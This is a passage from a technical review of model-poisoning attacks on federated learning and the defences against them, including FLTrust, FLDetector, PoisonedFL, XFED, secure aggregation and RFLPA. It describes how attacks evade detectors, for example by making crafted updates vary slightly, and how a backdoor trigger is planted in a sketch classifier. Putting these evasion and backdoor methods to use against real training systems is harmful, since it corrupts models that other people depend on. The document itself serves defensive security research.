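Averaged over the settings, FLTrust ranks first on both datasets, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. Its lead comes almost entirely from non-IID data. When all clients hold similar data, DnC does as well or better without any clean examples. This fits the original argument for a root dataset, that comparing clients with one another works badly when honest clients differ.

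When clients take several steps on CIFAR-10, DnC beats FLTrust by about four points, with both IID and non-IID data. This departs from the results in the original FLTrust paper, but Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with only one gradient step per round, so their experiments could not have revealed it. FLTrust probably does worse here because honest updates spread further from the server's reference during longer local training, and it then gives them less weight.

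FLTrust also lost more accuracy on non-IID MNIST than in the original tests, where its error stayed at about 0.05 or 0.06. The benchmark splits the data differently, drawing a separate mix of classes for each client, and includes several attacks that Cao and colleagues did not use.

Seven further attacks poison the clients' data, and some also send a crafted update. On MNIST, they succeeded on an average of 19% of target inputs with FLTrust, compared with 77% with FedAvg. FLTrust's average was the lowest of any defence. The original FLTrust paper reported at most 3% for the scaling attack. FLTrust defeats that attack mainly by shortening long updates, which does nothing against a backdoor that uses updates of normal length.

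The conditions still favoured FLTrust. The server's data came from the same distribution as the clients', all clients took part in every round, and none of the attacks targeted FLTrust.

### Harm that accumulates over thousands of rounds

Most defences judge each round separately and assume that an attack they have weakened in every round will stay weak. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) challenged this assumption with an attack called PoisonedFL, described in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Fang and Gong helped design FLTrust, and Gong also worked on FLDetector, so the study is not independent of those defences, though its authors had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

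They began by asking why earlier attacks often fade. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, they measured how often a malicious client pushed a parameter in the opposite direction from the previous round. For the attack of Fang and colleagues, the rate was around 10% in roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

To see how much these reversals matter, suppose a malicious client moves a parameter by one unit per round and reverses direction at random in 40% of rounds. Most of the pushes cancel out, so after 1,500 rounds the parameter is typically about 47 units from where it started, compared with 1,500 units if the client never reverses.

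PoisonedFL picks a random direction at the start and keeps pushing the global model that way. This works because moving a trained model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. The attacker controls fake clients and needs no knowledge of honest clients' data or the server's defence. The fake clients receive the global model like any others, so the attacker can check whether it is moving in the intended direction and adjust the size of the malicious updates accordingly.

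The experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so a sixth of the total were fake. A random tenth of the clients took part in each round, and training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues tested eight defences on five datasets, including Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. FLTrust's server held 100 clean examples, or 200 for Purchase and FEMNIST. FLDetector observed all the clients for 300 rounds, removed those it flagged and retrained the model with the median.

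The table gives testing error rates. The "best earlier attack" is the most damaging of seven other attacks. In five of those seven, the attacker could see every honest client's update.

| Dataset | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, best earlier attack | FLTrust, PoisonedFL | FLDetector, no attack | FLDetector, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
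| Purchase | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

On FEMNIST, PoisonedFL raised FLDetector's error from 0.30 to 0.91. The study covered 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, counting FedAvg, and in 29 of them the model ended up close to random guessing or worse. Xie and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with six different random directions, and the results for FLTrust hardly changed.

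The Purchase dataset was already difficult for FLTrust, which had only 200 root examples, or two per class. Even without an attack, FLTrust's error was more than twice FedAvg's 0.09.

Xie and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failure to its trust scores. On Purchase, a fake client received an average of 0.8% of the total trust in a round, compared with 0.7% for an honest one. FLTrust does not remember earlier rounds. The server ignores a fake client's update if it points away from the reference, but if the update points slightly towards the reference, the server moves the model a little further in the attacker's direction. FLTrust's weights never reverse this movement, so only the honest clients' training can undo it.

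The trust scores are averages over the whole of training, so they do not show how the fake clients gained influence in the early rounds. In a large model, a random direction should be almost at right angles to the reference and earn very little trust. But the reference may become unreliable once the attack has damaged the global model, because the server computes the reference from the current version of that model.

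### Why consistent attackers defeat FLDetector

FLDetector looks for clients whose updates change in ways the server did not predict. PoisonedFL's fake clients send similar updates in every round, and Xie and colleagues report that FLDetector classified all of these clients as honest on every dataset. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by adding a fixed vector to an honest gradient in every round.

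The error rates suggest that FLDetector also removed honest clients. If it had flagged nobody, retraining with the median should have given the same error as the median alone. But on Purchase, PoisonedFL raised the median's error to 0.71 without FLDetector and 0.99 with it.

The difference was larger for two older attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum. On MNIST, adding FLDetector to the median raised the error from 0.09 to 0.95 under Min-Max and from 0.06 to nearly 1.00 under Min-Sum. Honest clients train on random batches of data, so if the attackers' updates are more predictable, FLDetector may remove most of the honest clients and leave the attackers in the majority.

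FLDetector did work against other attacks. On four of the datasets, its error under four of the seven earlier attacks was the same as with no attack, presumably because it had removed every fake client. This was true even of the attack designed by Fang and colleagues, where the attacker knew every honest client's update.

### Looking for signs of PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues then designed detectors tailored to their own attack, PoisonedFL. The first counted how often each client's update changed sign from round to round, because the fake clients' updates never do. The second measured how close each client's update was to its nearest neighbours, because the fake clients all send the same update. They gave the second detector the number of fake clients, which a real server would not know.

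Both detectors identified the original attack accurately on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues then made the fake clients vary their updates slightly, either over time or from one client to another. With enough variation, the detectors failed, and the global model's error remained around 0.90. The attack still works despite the variation because most of each update points in the chosen direction.

The eight defences did not include FedREDefense, which checks whether training on a few synthetic examples could have produced an update. That test does not depend on whether a client is consistent. An update in a random direction should be hard to produce by training, so FedREDefense might be harder for PoisonedFL to evade.

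The study is also relevant to SafeFL, whose server builds a test set from how the global model changes over successive rounds. To help the older attacks, Xie and colleagues had fake clients reconstruct training data from the global models of 40 early rounds. A classifier trained on the reconstructed data had an error of 0.10 on real MNIST images and 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST. This supports the concern that a client could reconstruct SafeFL's test set in the same way.

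### Attackers that do not communicate

PoisonedFL's fake clients act together, whereas *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers compromised devices that never communicate, as might happen if malware infected many phones. Each device sees only its own data and the global models it receives. It changes its honest update in a harmful direction, using the global model's recent movement to estimate how large a change will look normal.

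The attack shows that attackers can do serious damage without coordinating or sending nearly identical updates. This matters for defences based on similarity between clients, such as FoolsGold and FLAME. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are unusually alike. FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models, removes the outliers, shortens long updates and adds noise.

The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when 20% of clients are malicious. The XFED columns show results for the more damaging of its two versions.

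| Aggregation rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81 | 84 | 77 | 62 |
| Median | 12 | 8 | 26 | 38 |
| FoolsGold | 36 | 3 | 54 | 11 |
| FLAME | 79 | 4 | 68 | 9 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Across all datasets, FLTrust lost 1.8 to 8.8 points under XFED, and FLAME lost 44 to 79. Mouri and colleagues accept that FLTrust withstands their attack but object that a root dataset violates the principle that a federated server stores no client data. This objection is too broad, because the provider can produce the root examples itself, as Cao and colleagues recommended.

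FLTrust's formula explains much of its success. The more damaging version of XFED shifts the client's honest update in exactly the opposite direction, which either shortens or reverses it. FLTrust restores a shortened update to full length and gives a reversed one no weight, provided that the honest update pointed towards the reference.

If an honest update points away from the reference, the server trusts the reversed version. Honest updates should point away more often with non-IID data, but most of the tests used IID data. The explanation also assumes that XFED's formula represents a change to the model. Mouri and colleagues describe it that way, but at one point their notation defines the same symbol as the whole local model.

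### Two conflicting results for PoisonedFL

The same table contradicts the earlier results for PoisonedFL. Xie and colleagues found that the attack raised FLTrust's error on Fashion-MNIST by 72 percentage points, but Mouri and colleagues measured a loss of 2.7 points on the same dataset. The attack evidently worked in both studies when the server had no defence, since FedAvg lost about 75 points in one and 74 in the other.

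The number of training rounds may explain much of the difference. Mouri and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST model for 250 rounds, compared with 6,000 in the original study. PoisonedFL's effect builds up gradually, and the attack also needs time to find an update size that the defence will accept, because it measures its success over the previous 50 rounds.

The studies also differ in how many clients took part and how similar their data were. Xie and colleagues varied both and found that neither made much difference to their attack, which makes the length of training a more likely cause. Neither team varied only the number of rounds, so this remains a guess. If it is correct, FLTrust may protect a model that trains quickly but not one that trains for thousands of rounds.

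### FLDetector and FedRecover tested again

Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector against their own attack, in which each malicious client stays close to the server's prediction. The table gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate, when 20% of clients are malicious.

| Dataset | One gradient step per round | Longer local training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
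| Fashion-MNIST | 0.30 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.17 |
| FEMNIST | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

On MNIST with one gradient step per round, FLDetector missed every attacker and flagged 45% of the honest clients. Khan and colleagues also tried smaller shares of malicious clients. They say FLDetector caught all the attackers in only one case, but their results include two, both on CIFAR-10 with one gradient step per round.

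The FEMNIST result is weak evidence of the adaptive attack's effectiveness, because FLDetector also missed every attacker on FEMNIST in a separate test that used the older attack of Fang and colleagues and added a little noise to the data. In its designers' own tests, FLDetector had caught every attacker on this dataset.

Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to the natural differences between the writers in FEMNIST, which give malicious updates more room to hide. But the original test used the same dataset. FLDetector flagged no one, which suggests that its first step found only one group of clients and concluded that there was no attack. A small change in the data or training settings could affect that decision for all clients at once.

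Detection rates also do not measure how much the adaptive attack harmed the model. In the designers' own adaptive test, updates close to the server's prediction did little damage, but PoisonedFL shows that predictable updates can destroy a model over a long enough training run.

Khan and colleagues tested how detection errors affect FedRecover by setting the error rates themselves instead of using those from their attack. A FEMNIST model that reached 82% accuracy without an attack fell to 66% when attackers targeted the trimmed mean. FedRecover brought it back to 74%, but only to 67% when the detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest clients. Having clients send exact updates for the first 20 rounds instead of the first 10 raised this to 70%.

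With the error rates the attack actually produced on FEMNIST, the server would have had no clients to remove, so FedRecover would have rebuilt the poisoned model.

FedRecover's saving in client work was also less clear than in the original tests. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients sent exact updates in 20% of the rounds. Training a new model from scratch with the same number of exact updates reached about 80%.

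### Six common faults in evaluations

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six faults that can make a defence look stronger than it is:

- About 30% tested only on MNIST, where even simple defences do well.
- About 50% used IID data.
- About 40% had clients send one gradient step per round, which slows training and gives attackers more rounds to act.
- Only 24% tested a large population of devices of which a few take part at a time.
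- About 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise, flipped labels or reversed signs.
- Only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

The original tests of FL-CLEANER, GAAvernor and FLTrust each had at least one of these faults.

Even papers that use non-IID data may understate the problem. The common method, which uses a parameter q, gives clients in the same group almost the same mix of classes, so an honest client resembles others in its group. The alternative draws each client's mix separately from a Dirichlet distribution and also gives clients different amounts of data, as in real datasets.

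Khan and colleagues compared the grouped and Dirichlet methods of dividing data among clients. They tested both on Fashion-MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation, under the attack of Fang and colleagues. As they made the clients' data more varied, accuracy fell from 84% to 75% with the grouped method and from 80% to 59% with the Dirichlet method. The original FLTrust and FLDetector experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used the grouped method.

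Overall accuracy can also hide whom an attack harms. In another test, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one. Under attack, the model classified 48% of test images correctly, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was only 27%. A defence that excludes honest clients with rare data could cause similar harm without much effect on overall accuracy.

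### Limiting the damage

Defenders can reply that a defence that doesn't stop every attack is still useful if it forces the attacker to control more clients or limits how far the model can move in each round.

There is good evidence that some defences make attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL defeated most of the defences with fake clients equal to only 5% of the number of honest clients. FLAME and Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, withstood that share and failed only when there were more fake clients. On Purchase, FLAME limited the error under the full attack to 0.28, compared with 0.99 for FedAvg. FLDetector forces attackers to behave consistently, which rules out several older attacks but not PoisonedFL.

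A limit per round is weaker protection because the total shift it allows grows with the number of rounds. In the earlier example with 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLTrust allows a sideways push of up to 0.19 reference lengths per round. If the attackers always push in the same direction and honest training doesn't correct the movement, they can shift the model by 9.5 reference lengths in 50 rounds and by 1,140 in 6,000.

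The reference normally gets shorter as the model improves, which tightens the limit. Damage to the model can lengthen the reference again and let the attackers take larger steps.

Xie and colleagues instead tested a limit on the model's total movement, with the server rescaling the overall change since the first round to a fixed length at the end of training. On Purchase, this lowered the error under PoisonedFL, but the error remained high because rescaling cannot change the direction in which the attackers moved the model.

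Training in fewer rounds gives attackers less time. In the original FedRecover experiment on MNIST, the model trained for 2,000 rounds with one gradient step in each, and the attack cut its accuracy from 96% to 81%. With longer local training, Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds, and the same attack cut accuracy from 98% to 96%. But they consider MNIST too easy. On FEMNIST, accuracy with the trimmed mean still fell 16 points in 200 rounds, even with longer local training.

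A very large population of clients may also help. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by about 342,000 users of the website Stack Overflow, with 50 users taking part in each round. The attack of Fang and colleagues did not affect plain averaging when fewer than 5% of clients were malicious. This suggests that an attacker who must stay within a length limit would need many clients to affect such a system. It does not show that plain averaging is safe at that scale, because averaging accepts updates of any length, and this attack keeps its updates small enough to pass a robust rule. Xie and colleagues also expect PoisonedFL to be harder to carry out among hospitals or banks, where the operator verifies each client before it joins.

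## 2022 to 2026: What deployed systems allow the server to see and store

In cross-silo federated learning, a consortium of verified members, such as hospitals, trains a model together, and up to about 100 organisations take part in every round. A cross-device system, such as one a company trains on its users' phones, can have anywhere from thousands to billions of clients, and the server selects a small fraction of them for each round. Researchers have tested most of the defences in conditions closer to the cross-silo setting, with all clients taking part and the server able to read every update.

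### How masks hide each update

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every parameter. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 25. A sends 3 + 40 + 7 = 50, B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10, and C sends 4 − 7 − 25 = −28. When the server adds these values, the masks cancel and leave 12, the sum of the updates. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range.

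If a phone loses its connection, its masks remain in the other clients' messages. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each client gives the others shares of its secrets, which the server can use to reconstruct those masks if more than half of the clients respond. A dishonest server could claim that a client had dropped out and then unmask its update, so each client also adds a second mask of its own. The other clients help the server remove one kind of mask or the other, but never both for the same client. The original design pairs every client with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version that reduces the overhead by pairing each client with only a few neighbours.

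A per-client score calculated from masked updates is meaningless. In the example, B's honest update of 5 reaches the server as −10, which FLTrust would treat as pointing the wrong way. The server can still test the sum on the server's clean data and discard the round if the model doesn't improve, but it cannot tell which client to exclude. An attacker with a client in every round could therefore stop training.

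There is some evidence that hiding individual updates protects clients. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested what a curious server could infer about clients that trained a model to recognise sketches. From one client's update, the server identified all five classes of sketch that the client held. This depended on a carefully chosen setting, and a simpler rule found only four. The server's reconstructions looked like generic examples of each class rather than the client's drawings. When the server saw only the average update of five or ten clients, it got 75% of the label counts right, which is worse than the 80% it would get by assuming equal numbers of every class. Each client took a single gradient step and trained only the model's last layer, so these results may not apply to ordinary training.

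### Calculating trust scores on hidden updates

Cryptography can let the server obtain a score for each client without seeing the client's update. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) does this for FLTrust's rule in four steps, using secret sharing. To share the number 6, for example, a client can choose a random line that has height 6 at x = 0, such as 6 + 4x. It gives one client the height at x = 1 and another the height at x = 2. Either height alone reveals nothing about the 6, but the two together determine the line and therefore the 6. Clients can calculate with shares, so they can work out an inner product without knowing the numbers in it.

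1. The server sends its reference update to the clients. Each client rescales its own update to the same length and distributes shares of it to the others.
2. The clients use these shares to calculate shares of each update's length and of its inner product with the reference.
3. The server combines the results to check each length and obtain each client's trust score.
4. The clients use the trust scores to combine their shares of the updates, and the server reconstructs only the weighted average.

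To reduce communication, RFLPA hides several numbers in each polynomial instead of one. It adds a step so that the server sees only the total of an inner product, not the partial sums that this packing would otherwise reveal. For example, the vectors (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1) have an inner product of 6. With two numbers in each polynomial and no added step, the server would see the partial sums 0, 15 and −9.

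Mai and colleagues report that RFLPA reduces communication and computation by over 75% compared with BREA, an earlier private defence that uses distances between clients. The size of the shares gives an idea of RFLPA's overhead relative to ordinary FLTrust, which this comparison does not measure. If 100 clients train a model with one million parameters, ordinary secret sharing would require each client to send 100 million numbers. Putting 20 numbers in each polynomial reduces this to five million, still five times the size of the update.

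Other private systems also report their speed in ways that are hard to compare. *EIFFeL* (2021), which lets the server enforce a chosen check on hidden updates, took 2.4 seconds per round on MNIST with 100 clients. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several servers and keeps updates private as long as at least one is honest. It can run FLTrust, Krum or the trimmed mean on encrypted updates, and is up to ten times faster than ELSA, an earlier system that only limits the length of updates.

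Clipping negative cosines to zero is also awkward to do privately, because secret sharing works best with additions and multiplications. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) replaces clipping with a degree-three polynomial. No polynomial can be zero for every negative cosine unless it is zero everywhere, so some updates that point away from the reference keep a little weight. The paper reports that this version of the defence worked as well as the original on CIFAR-10. RFLPA avoids the problem by revealing the cosine to the server, which then clips it.

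Revealing the cosine between a client's update and the server's reference creates a privacy risk, because the server chooses the reference. Perifanis and Pavlidis show that when a client takes one gradient step, the gradient of the last layer includes a value for each class that can be negative only if the client has examples of that class. A dishonest server could send a reference that is zero everywhere except in the position of one of these values, and learn the value's sign from the cosine. RFLPA's clients receive the reference and could notice such an odd one, but a malicious client can also use the reference to calculate its own trust score and choose the exact angle of its update.

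FLTrust is one of the easier defences to run privately because it needs only one inner product and one length per client. FedREDefense trains on synthetic examples many times for each client and compares every result with the client's update, which would take far more computation on hidden data.

### When a client rarely returns

Defences that rely on a client's history face a separate problem in phone-scale systems, because each client rarely takes part. If the server picks 1,000 of one million clients at random in each round, a client takes part once every 1,000 rounds on average. Over 2,000 rounds, about 13.5% of clients would never take part, and only about eight of the million would send the 11 updates that FLDetector needs to compare a client's updates with ten predictions. In the Stack Overflow experiment by Khan and colleagues, with about 342,000 users and 50 in each round, random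 selection would pick each user about once every 6,840 rounds.

When the client returns, the prediction has to cover a much larger change in the model. FLDetector starts from the client's last update and adds the estimated effect of every change in the model since then. Suppose a client has the loss (w − 1)⁴, so its gradient is 4(w − 1)³. In the last two rounds, the model has moved from 2.2 to 2.1 and then to 2.0, where the client's true gradient is 4. The server estimates a Hessian of about 15.9 from the first move.

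If the client took part in the previous round, its last gradient was 5.3 and the server predicts 3.7, which is close to the true gradient. If it last took part when the model was at 5, its last gradient was 256 and the server predicts about 208. An honest client that has not taken part recently can therefore look much more suspicious than an attacker that has.

FLTrust and the autoencoder of Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they judge each update without a record of the client. FedREDefense can also judge a client on its first appearance, but it saves time by reusing synthetic examples from earlier rounds. If most clients are new, the server has to start from random noise almost every time.

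### What the server would have to keep

A model with ten million four-byte parameters takes up 40 megabytes, and so does one client's update. Storing the latest update from every client would take 40 terabytes for a million clients and 800 megabytes for a consortium of 20 hospitals.

FedRecover needs more space because it keeps every update from every round. Over 2,000 rounds, the updates would take up 1.6 terabytes for the hospitals and 80 terabytes for the phone system with 1,000 clients per round. FedREDefense needs much less because it stores synthetic examples instead of updates. Ten small grey images with their labels take up about 32 kilobytes for each client, or 32 gigabytes for a million clients.

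A large company can afford to store 80 terabytes, so storage alone does not rule out these defences. The bigger problem is that the server would hold a long-term, readable record of each user's updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Encrypting the records would not be enough, because FLDetector also has to compute on them.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Most experiments assume that 20% to 30% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million devices to reach 25% of clients.

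"Back to the Drawing Board" (2022) proposed that an attacker controls at most about 0.1% of clients in data poisoning and 0.01% in model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device and altering the training software. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of deployed systems but also an interest in the conclusion.

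The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging at these limits, in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, but a fall of ten points on FEMNIST is large, since they say that even a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter in production. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, attackers who controlled 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and simply limiting the length of updates protected the model as well as more complicated rules did.

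These tests predate PoisonedFL, which pushes the model in one direction for thousands of rounds. They also covered only untargeted attacks, so they do not show whether a few clients could plant a backdoor.

The limits also depend on the size of the system. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25. At that price, buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of clients would cost $2.5 million for an app with a billion clients and $2,500 for an app with a million. The attacker would also have to pay someone to break into the phones and keep the malicious software working. Because an attacker could afford a much larger share of a small system, a single percentage is a poor limit for systems of different sizes.

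Fake clients could be cheaper still, because an attacker can run many of them on one computer with software that imitates phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test this. They assumed that production systems are adequately protected against fake accounts, and argued that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. Mouri and colleagues say that fake clients cost relatively little but may fail such checks. They consider malware a more realistic way to control a large share of clients, and cite examples such as Triada and Joker, which infected phones but did not attack federated learning.

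Recent papers do not establish what share of clients an attacker could realistically control. Xie and colleagues assume that the number of fake clients is 20% of the number of genuine ones. Khan and colleagues use 20% to stay comparable with earlier studies, and Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a production system. None of these figures is an estimate of what attackers have achieved.

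In a consortium of 20 hospitals, a single compromised member makes up 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning unlikely there, because members are under contract and use professionally maintained software. In their tests with 50 such clients, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging. Checks on a client's history are most practical in this setting, where deliberate attacks may be least likely. Hospitals could still send harmful updates by accident, for example after mislabelling scans, but FLDetector cannot detect a client that trains faithfully on bad data.

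### Who supplies the clean data

Private versions of FLTrust, such as RFLPA, *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* and *ByzSFL* (2025), still need a root dataset. *ByzSFL* combines FLTrust's scores with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

Mouri and colleagues object that a federated server should store no client data. Their objection is stronger when the provider cannot collect suitable examples itself. A company can pay people to write digits but cannot produce scans of a rare disease. One hospital could contribute scans with its patients' consent, but the reference data would then reflect that hospital's equipment and patients, and the other members would have to trust it.

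### A root dataset left over from fine-tuning

The clean data may cost much less when a provider starts with a model it has already trained centrally. Perifanis and Pavlidis studied this case in a tutorial for a summer school in October 2026. They fine-tuned a small image model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 40,000 sketches in ten classes. The model then classified 97.5% of test sketches correctly.

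In the federated stage, ten clients trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters, for 50 rounds. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, in a different mix of classes. The server kept 1,000 sketches from the central fine-tuning, 100 per class, as FLTrust's root dataset.

In the backdoor attack, malicious clients added a 32-pixel pattern to 20% of their training sketches and labelled those sketches as doughnuts. The table shows the malicious clients' share of the total weight and how often the backdoor worked. Without an attack, the model misclassified about 0.4% of sketches with the pattern as doughnuts.

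| Malicious clients | Weight, FedAvg | Weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34% | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust never excluded a client in these tests. When five clients were malicious, their trust scores averaged 0.16, compared with 0.43 for honest clients. Backdoor success fell by more than the attackers' weight did, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to the rescaling of updates. The defence slowed the backdoor but did not stop it, as success with five malicious clients rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, and many systems train for much longer.

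In a second attack, malicious clients relabelled their circles as doughnuts. With three malicious clients, the model mistook 12.6% of circles for doughnuts under FedAvg and 0.8% under FLTrust. With five, the attack had no effect under either rule. The three clients held 64% of all the circles, while the five were a different set of clients and held 21%. The number of malicious clients can therefore be a poor measure of an attack's strength when clients have different data.

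Perifanis and Pavlidis also report that FLTrust did not reduce accuracy when nobody attacked, but their test could hardly have detected a loss. They measured accuracy on sketches from the data used for central fine-tuning, where the model already scored 97.66% before federated training. A server that ignored every client would have kept that score. The starting model classified only 90.3% of the clients' own sketches correctly. They do not report how well the model learned from those sketches under FLTrust.

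Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each test once, and the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. Their study still shows why pretraining reduces the resources the defence needs. The provider already had suitable clean data, and FLTrust added only 6.4% to the running time. An update to the last layer is about 51 kilobytes, so storing one for each of a million clients would take 51 gigabytes instead of 40 terabytes. Smaller updates would also reduce the overhead of private scoring, although the study did not use secure aggregation.

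The provider's leftover data is of limited use as a root dataset, because providers add a federated stage to learn from data they could not collect centrally. As the clients' data differ more from the provider's, the model can learn more from them, but the root dataset becomes a less reliable standard for judging their updates.

### Use in production

None of the studies of FLTrust, FLDetector and similar defences reports a production system that uses one. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule federated applications used in practice, citing Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank. That may have changed since, and companies have reasons not to publish details of their defences.

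Perifanis and Pavlidis also prepared a live demonstration in which people at the summer school draw sketches on their own devices and some deliberately mislabel their drawings. They report no measurements from the demonstration, which uses FedMaestro, their company's software for running federated learning. They recommend that production systems include trust-based aggregation, secure aggregation, client authentication and a way to restore earlier versions of the model. A provider that followed this advice would need a protocol such as RFLPA, because FLTrust cannot score updates that ordinary secure aggregation has hidden.
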